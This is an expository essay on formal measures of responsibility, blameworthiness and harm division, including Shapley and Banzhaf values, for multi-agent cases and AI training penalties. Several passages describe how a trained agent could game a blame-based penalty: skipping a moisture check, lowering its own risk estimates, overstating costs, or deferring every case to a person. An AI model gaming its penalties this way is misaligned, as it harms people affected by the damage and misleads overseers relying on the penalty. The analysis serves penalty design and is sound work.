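The Jones result is harder to accept when everyone is in his position. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (Friedenberg and Halpern, 2019) describes 100 fishermen on a lake whose fish will die out if ten or more of them overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, so he overfishes too. The fish die out, but each fisherman's blameworthiness is close to 0 because he believed, correctly, that his own restraint would not have saved the fish. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) uses the term "responsibility gap" for group decisions that leave nobody individually responsible.

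Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility does not leave this gap. If all 100 fishermen overfish, 90 others have to stop before one fisherman's catch is decisive, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1/91. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner thought this measure might help divide a group's blame among its members, but they did not develop the idea.

Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, finds the gap unacceptable and fills it without any notion of a group. Suppose each member of a firing squad is certain that the others will kill the prisoner. A marksman who fires doesn't make the death more likely, but does make it more likely that he *causes* it. Beckers defines an actor whose act caused the harm as responsible if the actor could have made the harm less likely. Failing that, the actor is still responsible if it could have made its causing the harm less likely without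 making the harm itself more likely. In the graded version, the degree of responsibility is the sum of these two reductions in probability, with the second multiplied by a weight α. A robot that crosses soft ground, certain that the van will cross too, then has a degree of responsibility of α instead of 0.

Beckers gives priority to the probability of the harm because an action can make harm more likely while making the agent's choice less likely to be its cause. In one example, an assassin thinks there is a 0.6 chance that a colleague will set off a bomb. He flips a switch that makes the explosion certain but, because of the wiring, lowers the chance that the assassin's choice causes it from 0.6 to 0.4. A penalty for causing harm, with no term for how likely the harm is, would train an agent to flip the switch.

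### The blameworthiness of a group

Friedenberg and Halpern treat the fishermen as a group that could have acted together. They compare the probability of the harm as things stood with its probability after some joint effort, such as lobbying for a legal limit on catches or installing sensors on the boats. They then discount the difference by the cost of that effort, using the same formula as for one actor. The group's blameworthiness is the highest result over all the joint efforts open to it. It depends heavily on whether the fishermen could have organised such an effort, not on whether they would have wanted to. If no two of them speak the same language, the cost of coordinating is so high that the group's blameworthiness is close to 0.

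The same calculation gives a figure for every smaller group. A larger group is always at least as blameworthy as any group inside it, since it could have left the work to those members. To divide the whole group's blameworthiness among individuals, Friedenberg and Halpern propose three axioms:

- **Efficiency.** The members' shares add up to the blameworthiness of the whole group.
- **Symmetry.** Renaming the members does not change anyone's share.
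- **Strong monotonicity.** If a member adds at least as much to the blameworthiness of every group in one scenario as in another, that member's share is at least as large in the first scenario.

Young proved in 1985 that the Shapley value is the only division with these three properties, and Friedenberg and Halpern apply his theorem to blameworthiness.

The causal and game-theoretic approaches can therefore be combined. Here a causal model determines how much harm each group could have prevented and at what cost, and the Shapley value divides the resulting blame among the agents. Friedenberg and Halpern point out that someone with a different definition of group blame could still divide it in the same way.

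In the lawn example, suppose both drivers know the facts, and neither taking the detour nor agreeing to take it is a burden. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure assigns each vehicle a blameworthiness of 0 in version A, where one crossing is enough to ruin the lawn, and 1 in version B, where it takes two. The group's blameworthiness is 1 in both versions, and dividing it gives each vehicle a share of 1/2.

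Efficiency is the most disputable axiom. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew. The flavour comes from how the ingredients combine, so no ingredient accounts for a definite part of it. Anyone who agrees with Cooper will think that some group blame cannot be correctly divided.

### A committee vote

In Friedenberg and Halpern's main example, seven people vote on a bill that needs four votes to pass. They all agree that it should pass, but they may have reasons, such as their constituents' opinions, to vote no if it will pass without their vote. Five vote no, and the bill fails.

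The first member, who voted no, believed each of the other six had a 60% chance of voting yes. She also believed that any n members could apply social pressure at a cost of 100 each, which would raise everyone else's chance of voting yes by 5n percentage points. Changing her own vote would have cost a further 2,000. Setting N at 5,000 reproduces the published figures.

If nobody applies pressure and she votes no, the bill passes if at least four of the other six vote yes, which has probability 0.544. If all seven apply pressure, each of the six has a 95% chance of voting yes, and the bill passes with probability 0.998. Applying pressure therefore raises the probability by 0.453 at a cost of 700, so the group's blameworthiness is 0.453 × (5,000 − 700)/5,000 = 0.390. Changing her vote as well would barely raise the probability and would cost another 2,000, so the group's best alternative leaves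 her vote at no.

Acting alone, she would have done best to apply pressure and also change her vote. The bill would then have needed only three of the other six, each with a 65% chance of voting yes, and would have passed with probability 0.883. The gain of 0.338, discounted for a cost of 2,100, is 0.196. That is what she adds to an empty group. The other entries come from the same calculation for larger groups:

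| Other members already in the group | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blameworthiness she adds | 0.196 | 0.115 | 0.077 | 0.059 | 0.039 | 0.020 | 0.003 |

Her share is 0.073, the average of the seven entries. Given her beliefs, the other six members are interchangeable, so each gets about 0.053.

Friedenberg and Halpern then vary the beliefs and costs. If changing her vote costs 500 instead of 2,000, the group's figure stays at 0.390 but her share rises to 0.120, because changing her vote becomes the best option for more of the small groups. If she believes pressure is less effective, at 3n points instead of 5n, the group's figure falls to 0.317 but her share rises slightly, to 0.079. A member with the same beliefs who voted yes still gets 0.022, because she could have put pressure on the others.

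In the example, these variants apply to different members of the same committee, each judged by her own beliefs and costs, so the 0.073 and the 0.120 are not parts of one total. The shares add up only if the analyst uses one set of beliefs and costs for everyone, and Friedenberg and Halpern say it is unclear what a group's beliefs would be.

### Lowering the penalty without lowering the harm

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, most philosophers who write about what a person must know to be responsible treat blame as a response to what the person did, not as a way to bring about good consequences. A training penalty, by contrast, exists only for its consequences. If the penalty is proportional to the agent's blameworthiness, the agent can reduce it by behaving better or by changing the beliefs and costs that go into the formula.

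Suppose the robot must cross one of two lawns, one soft and one firm, and does not know which is which. Each lawn has a 50% chance of being the soft one, so δ is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 whichever it picks. The robot is never blameworthy, even though it ruins a lawn half the time. A moisture reading would prevent all the damage, but it takes a few seconds and cannot reduce a penalty that is already 0, so a robot trained on this penalty learns to skip the reading.

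However, a robot is sometimes better off checking whether the ground is soft. Suppose there is one lawn, with a 10% chance of being soft, and no second vehicle. The detour loses the robot 1 point, and the penalty is 5 times δ. A robot that doesn't check will cross and lose 0.5 points. A robot that checks will take the detour one time in ten and lose 0.1 points on average, so it gains from checking if the reading itself loses it less than 0.4 points. This assumes that the robot's probabilities are accurate. If training also adjusts the part of the software that estimates them, lowering the estimate to 1% can reduce the penalty as much as a real improvement in behaviour. A designer can guard against this by training the estimates only for accuracy.

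Software that has no variable for soft ground is a more extreme case. *Ignorance as an excuse, formally* (Kubyshkina, Pereira and Petrolo, 2025) builds a logic on the philosopher Rik Peels's account of when ignorance excuses. A father who gives his daughter poisoned chocolate has a full excuse if the possibility of poison never occurred to him and he had no reason to suspect it. If he had heard on the news that someone was poisoning chocolate nearby, he has only a partial excuse. This seems right for a person, but a penalty that excused software in the same way would reward designers for leaving risks out of it.

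Costs create a simpler incentive, which is to overstate them. If the robot reports that the detour costs 6 when it costs 2, its blameworthiness in the first row of the earlier table falls from 0.375 to 0.125. The committee member can cut her share from 0.120 to 0.073 by claiming that changing her vote would cost 2,000 instead of 500. A group's blameworthiness also depends on the cost of coordinating, so companies whose robots have no way to communicate would get lower penalties than companies that had built their robots to do so.

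The discount causes a problem even when the costs are accurate, because the reward already includes them. Suppose the detour takes 2 points off the robot's reward and the penalty is 5 times its blameworthiness. Without the discount, the penalty for crossing is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5, so the robot takes the detour. With the discount, the penalty is 5 × 0.375 = 1.875, so the robot crosses. The discount makes sense for a judge who has no other way to account for what the actor would have given up. In training, it counts the same cost twice, and a designer can leave it out.

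### Whose beliefs to use instead

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also let the analyst assess blame using the beliefs an actor should have had, as with a drunk driver who sincerely thinks he is safe to drive.

One option is to use the designer's own model, such as the simulator in which the agent trains. In the example of the two lawns, the simulator records that the left one is soft, so δ is 1 if the robot picks left and 0 if it picks right. A robot that picks without taking the moisture reading is penalised half the time, which makes the reading worth taking. Mu and Najib also leave out the agents' beliefs. For their two cars at the snowy junction, they use a model of the junction to calculate the probability of a crash, then divide that probability between the cars with the Shapley value. The first car gets 0.64 and the second 0.24, because the first was more likely to have stopped if it had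 braked.

This no longer excuses honest ignorance, so an agent incurs the penalty even when it had no way to know about the harm. That would be unfair if the penalty were meant as blame, but in training it mostly adds noise. A more serious drawback is that the model contains only the harms its designer thought of. Designers cannot list every harm, which is why researchers turned to side-effect penalties.

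A designer can also keep the agent's beliefs but count "look first" among the actions it could have taken. Picking a lawn blindly then has a δ of 0.5 relative to taking the reading and crossing the firm lawn. Someone still has to decide which enquiries to count as available actions.

Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, proposes a way to measure what a company using AI ought to have known. The score for a fact is 1/(1 + t/τ) × (1 − e), where t is the time needed to establish the fact, e is the error rate of the method used and τ is a reference time chosen to suit the context. The company counts as knowing the fact if its best available method scores above some threshold. Applied to the robot with τ at one minute, a moisture reading that takes three seconds and is wrong 5% of the time scores 0.90, while a perfect soil survey that takes an hour scores 0.02. The robot should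 have known what the sensor would have shown, but not what the survey would have shown. However, the score only covers methods the company has, so the company could avoid being counted as knowing by never fitting the sensor. Preventing this would require a standard for what equipment a robot should carry. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner expect little agreement even on what a reasonable person would have believed.

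*Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration* (Qi, Schölkopf and Jin, 2024) applies an expected standard of knowledge to systems in which an AI model decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a person. Under this standard, the model should always consider whether asking the person would help. If the model decides a case wrongly, it and whoever designed the rule for passing cases on are responsible, even if the person would have made the same mistake. If the model passes on a case and the person gets it wrong, the person is responsible. This rule may be sensible for an investigation, but using it as a penalty in training would teach the model to pass every case to the person, unless the model was also penalized for asking.

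## The Shapley value as a division of harm

Friedenberg and Halpern used the Shapley value to divide a group's blameworthiness, but the same rule can divide the harm itself. It is an obvious candidate for splitting a repair bill because its only input is the table of coalition values H(S) and the shares always add up to the harm. It requires no estimate of what anyone believed and no search for contingencies.

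### Averaging over orders

Start with every actor taking its default action, then switch the actors one at a time to what they really did. Each switch adds some amount of harm, possibly zero. The amount depends on who has already switched, so the Shapley value averages over every possible order. With n actors there are n! orders, and the share of actor i is

(1/n!) × Σ [H(P ∪ {i}) − H(P)],

where the sum runs over all the orders and P is the set of actors that come before i in each one.

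Suppose that, in version A of the lawn example, the groundskeeper was responsible for locking the gate but left it open. Neither vehicle could have got past a locked gate, and repairing the lawn costs $600. The harm is then $600 for any set that contains the groundskeeper and at least one vehicle, and zero for every other set.

| Order | Groundskeeper adds | Robot adds | Second vehicle adds |
|---|---|---|---|
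| Groundskeeper, robot, vehicle | 0 | 600 | 0 |
| Groundskeeper, vehicle, robot | 0 | 0 | 600 |
| Robot, groundskeeper, vehicle | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot, vehicle, groundskeeper | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Vehicle, groundskeeper, robot | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Vehicle, robot, groundskeeper | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 400 | 100 | 100 |

Many orders repeat the same calculation, because what an actor adds depends only on which actors came before it, not on how they lined up. The members of a set S come before i, and everyone else after, in |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! of the orders. Grouping the orders this way gives the same share as a weighted sum over sets:

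Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [H(S ∪ {i}) − H(S)],

where S now runs over every set that does not contain i. With three actors, the weight is 1/3 for the empty set, 1/6 for each single actor and 1/3 for the pair. The robot adds $600 only when it joins the groundskeeper alone, so its share is 1/6 × 600 = $100. The groundskeeper adds $600 to the robot, to the second vehicle and to the pair, so the groundskeeper's share is (1/6 + 1/6 + 1/3) × 600 = $400.

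The weights for each set size add up to 1/n, so the committee member's share in the previous section was a plain average of seven entries.

### Four properties that fix the shares

The vehicles crossed in one particular order, so averaging over orders that didn't occur must be justified. The usual justification is that the Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies efficiency, symmetry, the null-player property and additivity.

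Efficiency ensures that the agents' shares add up to exactly the total harm. This closes the gap in the overfishing example, because the Shapley value assigns each of the 100 fishermen 1/100 of the loss of the fish. Triantafyllou and colleagues checked efficiency in a simulation in which four agents all made the wrong move at every step. The Shapley value distributed the whole loss however many of them would have had to act differently to prevent it.

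Symmetry requires that two actors receive equal shares if they add the same harm to every set of the other actors, so a company can't pay less because its robot comes later in the list. Symmetry also rules out using only a few convenient orders. *Self-Duality and Transfer in Voting Games* (Abe, 2026) describes a rule that averages one fixed order with its reverse. For the lawn, if the fixed order is robot, second vehicle, groundskeeper, that rule assigns $300 to the second vehicle and nothing to the robot, though the two did the same thing.

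Symmetry, however, depends only on added harm. The robot's operator and the other driver get equal shares even if only the operator was warned about the soft ground. An analyst who thinks this unfair has to build the difference into the coalition values, as Friedenberg and Halpern did by dividing blameworthiness.

The null-player property gives a share of zero to anyone who adds nothing to any set. A third robot that kept to the path has no share of the harm, however close to the lawn it was. According to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Shapley value*, Shapley listed only three axioms because he worded efficiency to cover this case too.

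Additivity requires that if the same three actors also broke a fence, dividing the two bills separately and adding up each actor's shares gives the same result as dividing the combined bill. Without additivity, the parties would argue about whether to treat the morning as one incident or two. Designers of side-effect penalties have a similar reason to want it, since an agent's penalty in training is usually a sum over many steps.

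Together, the four properties leave only one answer for the lawn:

1. Imagine a $600 harm that occurs only if the groundskeeper and the robot both act. The second vehicle pays nothing, and the other two pay $300 each.
2. Imagine another that occurs only if the groundskeeper and the second vehicle both act. They also pay $300 each.
3. Add the two tables. They match the real one except when all three actors act, where the sum is $1,200 instead of $600.
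4. Subtract a $600 harm that occurs only if all three act, which they would split at $200 each.

The groundskeeper pays 300 + 300 − 200 = $400, and each vehicle pays 300 − 200 = $100. Shapley's theorem holds because any table of coalition values breaks down into pieces like these.

### Young's alternative

Additivity is the hardest of the four properties to defend as a matter of fairness. It keeps shares consistent when harms are added together, but it doesn't obviously address the complaint of someone to whom a rule assigns too large a share. *Axiomatizing the Shapley Value Without Linearity* (Young, 1982) showed that the theorem doesn't need additivity. It kept efficiency and symmetry and replaced the other two properties with monotonicity in contributions, the strong monotonicity that Friedenberg and Halpern apply to blame. If an actor adds at least as much harm to every set in one case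 as in another, its share in the first case must be at least as large.

This implies that an actor that adds the same amounts in two cases has the same share in both, and Young's proof uses only this implication. The null-player property follows from it. If no set of actors causes any harm, efficiency and symmetry give every actor a share of zero. An actor that adds nothing to any set in another case adds the same amounts as it would in that one, so its share is also zero.

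The same kind of comparison determines the shares for the lawn without additivity. Suppose a $600 harm occurs only if the groundskeeper and the robot act and the second vehicle doesn't. The robot adds the same amounts as in the real case, $600 to the groundskeeper alone and nothing to any other set, so its share must be the same in both. The second vehicle's only effect in the imaginary case is to lower the harm by $600 when it joins the other two. It would have the same effect if the three actors together produced a $600 benefit and no smaller group had any effect. They would split that benefit equally, so the second vehicle's share is −$200. The imaginary harm is zero when all three act, so the groundskeeper and the robot must pay $200 between them, and by symmetry they pay $100 each. The robot therefore pays $100 in the real case too. By the same argument, so does the second vehicle, and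 the groundskeeper pays the remaining $400.

Monotonicity in contributions is a good property for a rule that people will apply to many accidents. The robot's company can't pay more because of a fact about the other parties that doesn't change the robot's own effect. If an investigation finds that the robot added more damage in every combination than first thought, its share can't go down.

Young also discusses Nimrod Megiddo's weaker requirement that nobody's share should fall if the total harm rises while the harm done by every smaller group stays the same. Megiddo showed that the nucleolus, another well-known rule for dividing joint costs, violates this requirement.

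The Shapley value satisfies Young's condition but lacks performance monotonicity. The condition compares how much harm an actor adds to each set of other actors, and an actor can improve its behaviour without adding less harm to every set.

### Why Baier and colleagues chose it

Baier and colleagues calculate individual responsibility in two steps. They first identify the groups of actors responsible for an outcome. They then assign a coalition value of 1 to any set of actors that contains a responsible group and 0 to any other set, and compute each actor's Shapley value. They acknowledge that game theory has other indices and say they chose the Shapley value "for its familiarity and its canonicity".

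Their objection that Chockler and Halpern's degree ignores how many responsible groups an actor belongs to is stronger. In their example, one actor could have prevented the harm with either of two partners. The degree is the same for all three, while the Shapley value gives that actor 2/3 and each partner 1/6. This is a good reason to reject the degree when ranking actors within one case, but it doesn't favor the Shapley value over other averages, since any average that gives some weight to every group would also put that actor first. The Shapley value differs from those other averages in its efficiency, which means that the actors' shares always add up to the total harm.

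The same approach gives Suzy and Billy 1/2 each, as Baier and colleagues report in their survey, because both did the same thing with the same information.

One of their examples shows how much depends on the first of the two steps. A prisoner dies if guard 1 loads a gun and guard 2 fires it, or if guard 3 fires another gun that is already loaded. Guard 1 loads, guard 2 does not fire, and guard 3 then kills the prisoner. Baier and colleagues define three kinds of responsible group, and each gives different shares:

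| What makes a group responsible | Guard 1 | Guard 2 | Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the start, it could have made sure the prisoner lived | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |
| At some point in the actual events, it could still have made sure of this, given what it knew | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| By acting differently, it would have saved him, given how the others planned to act | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The last row assumes that guard 3 would have held fire if guard 1 had not loaded and guard 2 had not fired. If guard 3 had planned to fire regardless, guard 3 would get everything in that row too. Investigators usually have to guess whether a person had such a plan, but they may be able to rerun a software agent in the altered situation and see what it does.

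### What the other actors do instead

Every row of that table uses the same formula, and only the coalition values differ. The axioms don't specify what the actors outside a coalition do while those inside it behave as they did.

The lawn examples use default actions, which can express duties and reasonable standards. But somebody has to choose the defaults, and that choice can determine who pays. If the groundskeeper's default is to leave the gate open, the groundskeeper pays nothing and each vehicle pays $300.

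Mu and Najib avoid naming a default by assuming that everyone outside the set does whatever makes the harm least likely. For their two cars at the snowy junction, neither of which brakes, the coalition values are:

| Cars that act as they did | Lowest crash probability the others could achieve |
|---|---|
| Both | 1 |
| First car only | 0.6 |
| Second car only | 0.2 |
| Neither | 0.12 |

If the first car switches first, it adds 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 to the probability of a crash. If it switches second, it adds 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The average is 0.64. The second car adds 0.2 − 0.12 = 0.08 if it switches first and 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 if it switches second, for an average of 0.24. The shares add up to 0.88, the avoidable part of the risk.

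Mu and Najib intend the car with the better chance of stopping to get the larger share, since they want responsibility to reflect what each agent was able to do. But this means worse brakes reduce a car's share. If the second car's brakes had not worked at all, its share would be 0 and the first car's would rise to 0.8. A company could therefore lower its own share, and raise someone else's, by neglecting maintenance. The analyst can prevent this by defining the default action as braking with properly maintained brakes.

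Minimising the harm can also require too much of the outsiders. If the second vehicle could have kept the robot out by parking across the entrance, the robot's share in version A falls from half the harm to none, and the second vehicle's rises from half to all of it. Few people would accept that division, since both did the same thing and only one could have blocked the other.

Triantafyllou and colleagues define the value of a set S of agents as how much the whole system's return would improve on what actually happened if the members of S switched to their best joint policy while everyone else behaved as before. At the junction, if only a crash counts, the first car could have cut the crash probability by 0.8, the second by 0.4, and both together by 0.88. The first car's share is the average of the reduction it could achieve alone, 0.8, and the reduction it would add to the second car's,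 0.88 − 0.4 = 0.48. This average is again 0.64, and the second car's share is again 0.24.

The results differ when the return includes anything besides harm. Suppose the lawn is worth 5 points, each vehicle gains 1 point from the short cut, and either crossing ruins the lawn. If both vehicles cross, their joint return is 2 − 5 = −3 points, compared with 0 if they had taken the path. Triantafyllou and colleagues would divide this 3-point shortfall, assigning 1.5 points to each vehicle, while a division of the harm would assign 2.5 to each. If the lawn were worth only 1.5 points, crossing together would be the best joint policy, and their method would assign no blame.

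That may be the right way to judge a team with a common goal. It is less suitable for a side-effect penalty, because the agent's reward already includes the time it saves. Suppose a robot working alone gains 1 point by crossing a lawn worth 1.5. Its penalty would be 0.5, the damage minus the gain, so it would cross. A penalty of 1.5 for the harm itself would stop it. The cost discount caused the same double counting in the measure of blameworthiness.

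### Harm caused and harm prevented

Mu and Najib's values and those of Triantafyllou and colleagues lead to the same shares at the junction because one table is the dual of the other. If N is the set of all the actors, the dual of H is

H*(S) = H(N) − H(N \ S),

where N \ S means everyone except the members of S. H(S) is the harm that the members of S cause when everyone else takes the default. H*(S) is the harm that they would have prevented by taking the default themselves when everyone else acted as they did. *Proportional marginal effects for global sensitivity analysis* (2022) describes the dual as the shortfall due to a group, and in voting, according to Abe, it measures the group's power to block a decision instead of its power to pass one.

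The Shapley value is the same for both. When actor i joins S in the dual, it adds

H*(S ∪ {i}) − H*(S) = H(N \ S) − H(N \ (S ∪ {i})).

The right-hand side is also what i adds in the original table when it joins the n − |S| − 1 actors outside S ∪ {i}. Exchanging |S| and n − |S| − 1 in the weight |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! only swaps the two factorials, so each added amount has the same weight in both sums. Equivalently, undoing the actors' behaviour in one order attributes the same amount to each actor as adding it in the reverse order.

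With the open gate, the groundskeeper could have saved the lawn alone, but the two vehicles could have saved it only together. If the actors switch back to their default actions one at a time, the groundskeeper's switch saves the lawn in four of the six possible orders, and each vehicle's switch saves it in one. The groundskeeper's share is therefore $400 and each vehicle's is $100, as before.

Parties to a dispute therefore don't have to agree on whether to measure the harm each actor caused or the harm each could have prevented. An investigator can also use whichever table is easier to simulate. If a log of the accident exists, removing one actor's behaviour at a time may be simpler than simulating what would have happened if everyone had taken the default.

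Abe turns this equality into an axiom, self-duality, for yes-or-no outcomes such as a vote passing or a lawn dying. Additivity doesn't work for these outcomes, because the sum of two yes-or-no tables can contain a 2. The usual substitute is transfer, which Pradeep Dubey introduced in 1975. Applied to harm, it requires an actor's shares for "at least one of two harms occurs" and "both occur" to add up to its shares for the two harms separately. Abe proves that the Shapley value follows from self-duality, efficiency, symmetry and the null-player property if transfer is assumed only for outcomes where no single actor is indispensable. This strengthens the case for the Shapley value for someone who finds self-duality more plausible than transfer.

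However, because the Shapley value is self-dual, an actor's share doesn't show whether it could have prevented the harm alone. Version B of the lawn is the dual of version A. Neither vehicle could have saved the lawn alone in version A, and either could have in version B, yet each vehicle's share is one half in both. More generally, *Young's axiomatization of the Shapley value* (2008) notes that the dual of a convex table, in which an actor adds at least as much to a larger set as to a smaller one inside it, is concave, with the inequality reversed. The Shapley value therefore gives the same shares for a harm that builds up as more actors join and for its dual, in which the first actors do most of the damage. This may not matter to an insurer splitting the bill, but a robot deciding whether to take the detour couldn't tell from its share whether the detour could save the lawn.

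### Shares as part of an agent's goals

Mu and Najib also consider agents that know how their responsibility will be calculated. They define an agent's utility as its expected payoff minus λ times its share of responsibility, where λ sets how much responsibility counts. They compute Nash equilibria, which are combinations of strategies in which no agent gains by changing only its own strategy. They treat the probability of each action as an unknown and solve for values at which every action an agent sometimes takes gives it the same utility. They leave agents that learn from such a utility to future work.

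The junction is small enough to show what this kind of utility does. Applying the same definition of the coalition values to each combination of actions gives these shares:

| | Second car brakes | Second car does not brake |
|---|---|---|
| First car brakes | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0.08 |
| First car does not brake | 0.48 and 0 | 0.64 and 0.24 |

The first number in each cell is the first car's share. Suppose that either car loses 1 point by braking, that a crash does 10 points of damage to other people, and that λ is 10. Braking reduces the first car's penalty by at least 4.8 points, so it brakes. Braking would then reduce the second car's penalty by only 0.8 points, so it doesn't brake. The probability of a crash is 0.2. This is sensible because the second car would lose 1 point by braking and prevent only 0.8 points of expected damage.

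Now suppose a car loses 7 points by braking. If the first car brakes and the second doesn't, the probability of a crash falls from 1 to 0.2, which prevents 8 points of expected damage. But the first car's penalty falls by only 6.4 points, because the second car bore part of the responsibility, so in equilibrium neither car brakes. Raising λ to 11 would make the first car brake. A designer can do that in training, where the penalties don't have to add up to the damages owed.

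## Banzhaf, other semivalues and the marginal contribution

Someone who sets a training penalty or ranks actors by how much difference they make may be able to drop the efficiency axiom, unlike an insurer splitting a repair bill. In *Value theory without efficiency*, Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1981) worked out which rules satisfy all of Shapley's axioms except possibly efficiency, and called them semivalues. In a report version of the work, they accept that efficiency is a natural requirement for fair division.

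### Weights on set size

Every semivalue is a weighted average of the harm an actor adds to each set of the other actors. The weights are never negative, add up to 1, and depend only on the number of actors in the set. They must add up to 1 because a semivalue has to attribute to each actor exactly the harm it causes independently of the others. If the robot also knocks over a $50 sign, it adds $50 to every set, so a semivalue must attribute $50 to it for the sign.

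In the earlier example of the lawn with the open gate, the $600 harm requires the groundskeeper and at least one vehicle. Each actor can join nobody, either one of the others, or both.

| | Shapley value | Banzhaf value | Marginal contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on joining nobody | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Weight on joining each single actor | 1/6 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Weight on joining both others | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1 |
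| Groundskeeper | $400 | $450 | $600 |
| Robot | $100 | $150 | $0 |
| Second vehicle | $100 | $150 | $0 |
| Total | $600 | $750 | $600 |

*Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) explains that the Shapley value weights all set sizes equally, while the Banzhaf value weights all sets equally. The marginal contribution uses only the largest set. The marginal contributions add up to the bill here by coincidence, and they did not in either version with the two vehicles alone.

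*Beta Shapley* (Kwon and Zou, 2021) shows that if two semivalues always give shares with the same total, they are the same semivalue. The Shapley value is therefore the only efficient semivalue, meaning the only one whose shares always add up to the harm.

### The Banzhaf value as a series of coin tosses

An actor's Banzhaf value is the harm it adds, on average, when a separate fair coin toss decides whether each other actor takes its actual action or its default action. In the table above, the robot adds $600 only if the groundskeeper takes the actual action and the second vehicle takes the default. The probability of that is 1/4, so the robot's value is $150. The groundskeeper adds $600 unless both vehicles take their default actions. The probability of that is 3/4, so the groundskeeper's value is $450.

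Kwon and Zou's general formula amounts to letting the coins be biased. If each coin lands heads with probability t, then on average the robot adds 600 × t(1 − t) and the groundskeeper adds 600 × [1 − (1 − t)²].

- With t = 1/2, these are the Banzhaf values.
- With t = 1, all the others do what they really did, and the results are the marginal contributions, $0 and $600.
- If t is itself random, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely, the averages are $100 and $400, the Shapley values.

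With many actors, fair coins almost always produce a set containing about half of them, so the values can add up to far more or far less than the harm. Suppose a committee of eleven makes a harmful decision unanimously, when six votes would have been enough. Each member is decisive if exactly five of the other ten coins land heads, which has probability 252/1,024, or about 0.25. The eleven values add up to 2.7 times the harm. If the decision had needed all eleven votes, each value would be 1/1,024 of the harm and the total about 1%.

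The overfishing example is more extreme. Ten of the 100 fishermen are enough to destroy the stock, so a fisherman is decisive only if exactly nine of the other 99 coins land heads. Each fisherman's Banzhaf value is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁸ of the loss, which in practice again leaves nobody responsible.

*Dimensions of Power* (2026), a guide to such indices, describes another weakness. An actor can add harm to some sets and reduce it in others, and the two effects can cancel when every set has equal weight. Suppose three robots each turn a sprinkler valve to its opposite position. The valve starts closed, so after three turns it is open and floods a $600 lawn. A robot adds $600 of harm when it joins nobody or both others, and removes $600 when it joins either one alone. Each robot's Banzhaf value is 0, although any of them could have saved the lawn by leaving the valve alone. Each robot's Shapley value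 is $200.

### Merging two actors

The main formal argument for the Banzhaf value is that two actors' joint share stays the same if an analyst counts them as one. This property is called 2-efficiency. Casajus (2010), in *Amalgamating players, symmetry, and the Banzhaf value*, describes the merger as one player sitting on another's shoulders, so that the first belongs to a set whenever the second does.

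Suppose the robot's company buys the second vehicle, and the analyst treats the two as a single fleet. The harm now requires both the groundskeeper and the fleet, and the Shapley and Banzhaf values each assign $300 to the groundskeeper and $300 to the fleet. The merger leaves the vehicles' combined Banzhaf value at $300 but raises their combined Shapley value from $200 to $300, which costs the company $100. If a $600 harm instead requires all three actors, merging the vehicles lowers their combined Shapley value from $400 to $300.

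This matters for software, where it is often unclear what counts as one actor. A robot's planner, vision model and motor controller could be one actor or three. With the Banzhaf value, the choice doesn't affect the robot's total, but it can affect the values assigned to others. The groundskeeper's value falls from $450 to $300 when the vehicles are treated as one actor.

Casajus proves that the Banzhaf value is the only rule that satisfies 2-efficiency and gives an actor exactly the amount it adds whenever it adds the same amount to every set of other actors. Earlier proofs, including one of his own, also assumed symmetry, but he shows that symmetry follows from these two properties.

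Casajus and Takeng (2024), in *Second-order productivity, second-order payoffs, and the Banzhaf value*, describe an older result by Ehud Lehrer, which combines 2-efficiency with the usual rule for two actors. Under that rule, each actor gets the harm it would have done alone, plus half of any further harm that the two do together. These requirements are enough to determine the values for the lawn:

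1. Merge the groundskeeper and the robot. Together they do $600 of harm without the second vehicle, which adds nothing, so their values must add up to $600.
2. Merge the groundskeeper and the second vehicle. By the same reasoning, their values must add up to $600.
3. Merge the two vehicles. They do no harm without the groundskeeper and vice versa, so the vehicles' values must add up to $300.

The only solution is $450 for the groundskeeper and $150 for each vehicle.

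These add up to $750. Scaling them down to $600 would assign $360 to the groundskeeper and $120 to each vehicle, but the vehicles' joint share would then rise from $240 to $300 if they merged. Rescaling therefore removes the reason for choosing the Banzhaf value, which is that merging two parties leaves their joint share unchanged.

Defenders of the Banzhaf measure think its total needs no correction. In a history of how people have measured voting power, Felsenthal and Machover (2004) argue that writers confused a voter's influence with a share of a fixed prize, and then wrongly treated influence as something to add up and distribute. Two people can each have a great deal of influence over the same decision, just as two safety systems can each prevent the same accident. Du and Chen take a similar view of their degrees of responsibility.

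That is a good argument for using the Banzhaf value to measure influence, but not for using it to divide costs. *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018), a review of these measures, considers it unsuitable for dividing a payoff. An investigator could reasonably use it to decide which component to redesign first, provided that the other components' behaviour can sensibly be modelled as independent fair coin flips.

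### What other weights trade

Coalition values often come from simulations, which can be noisy. Wang and Jia (2022), in *Data Banzhaf*, studied this problem in data valuation, where the actors are training examples and the value of a set is the accuracy of a model trained on it. Training is partly random, so the same set can produce a different accuracy each time. They scored 20 images in five runs and compared the rankings. The average rank correlation between runs was about 0.001 for the marginal contribution, 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.856 for the Banzhaf value.

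Wang and Jia explain that an error does the most damage where a measure puts the most weight, and the Banzhaf value avoids this weakness by weighting all coalitions equally. They prove that no other semivalue tolerates a larger worst-case error before the error reverses the order of two clearly distinguishable examples. But a stable ranking isn't always the most useful one. When they used the scores to find mislabelled examples, the Banzhaf value did best on 6 of 13 datasets and the Shapley value on 3.

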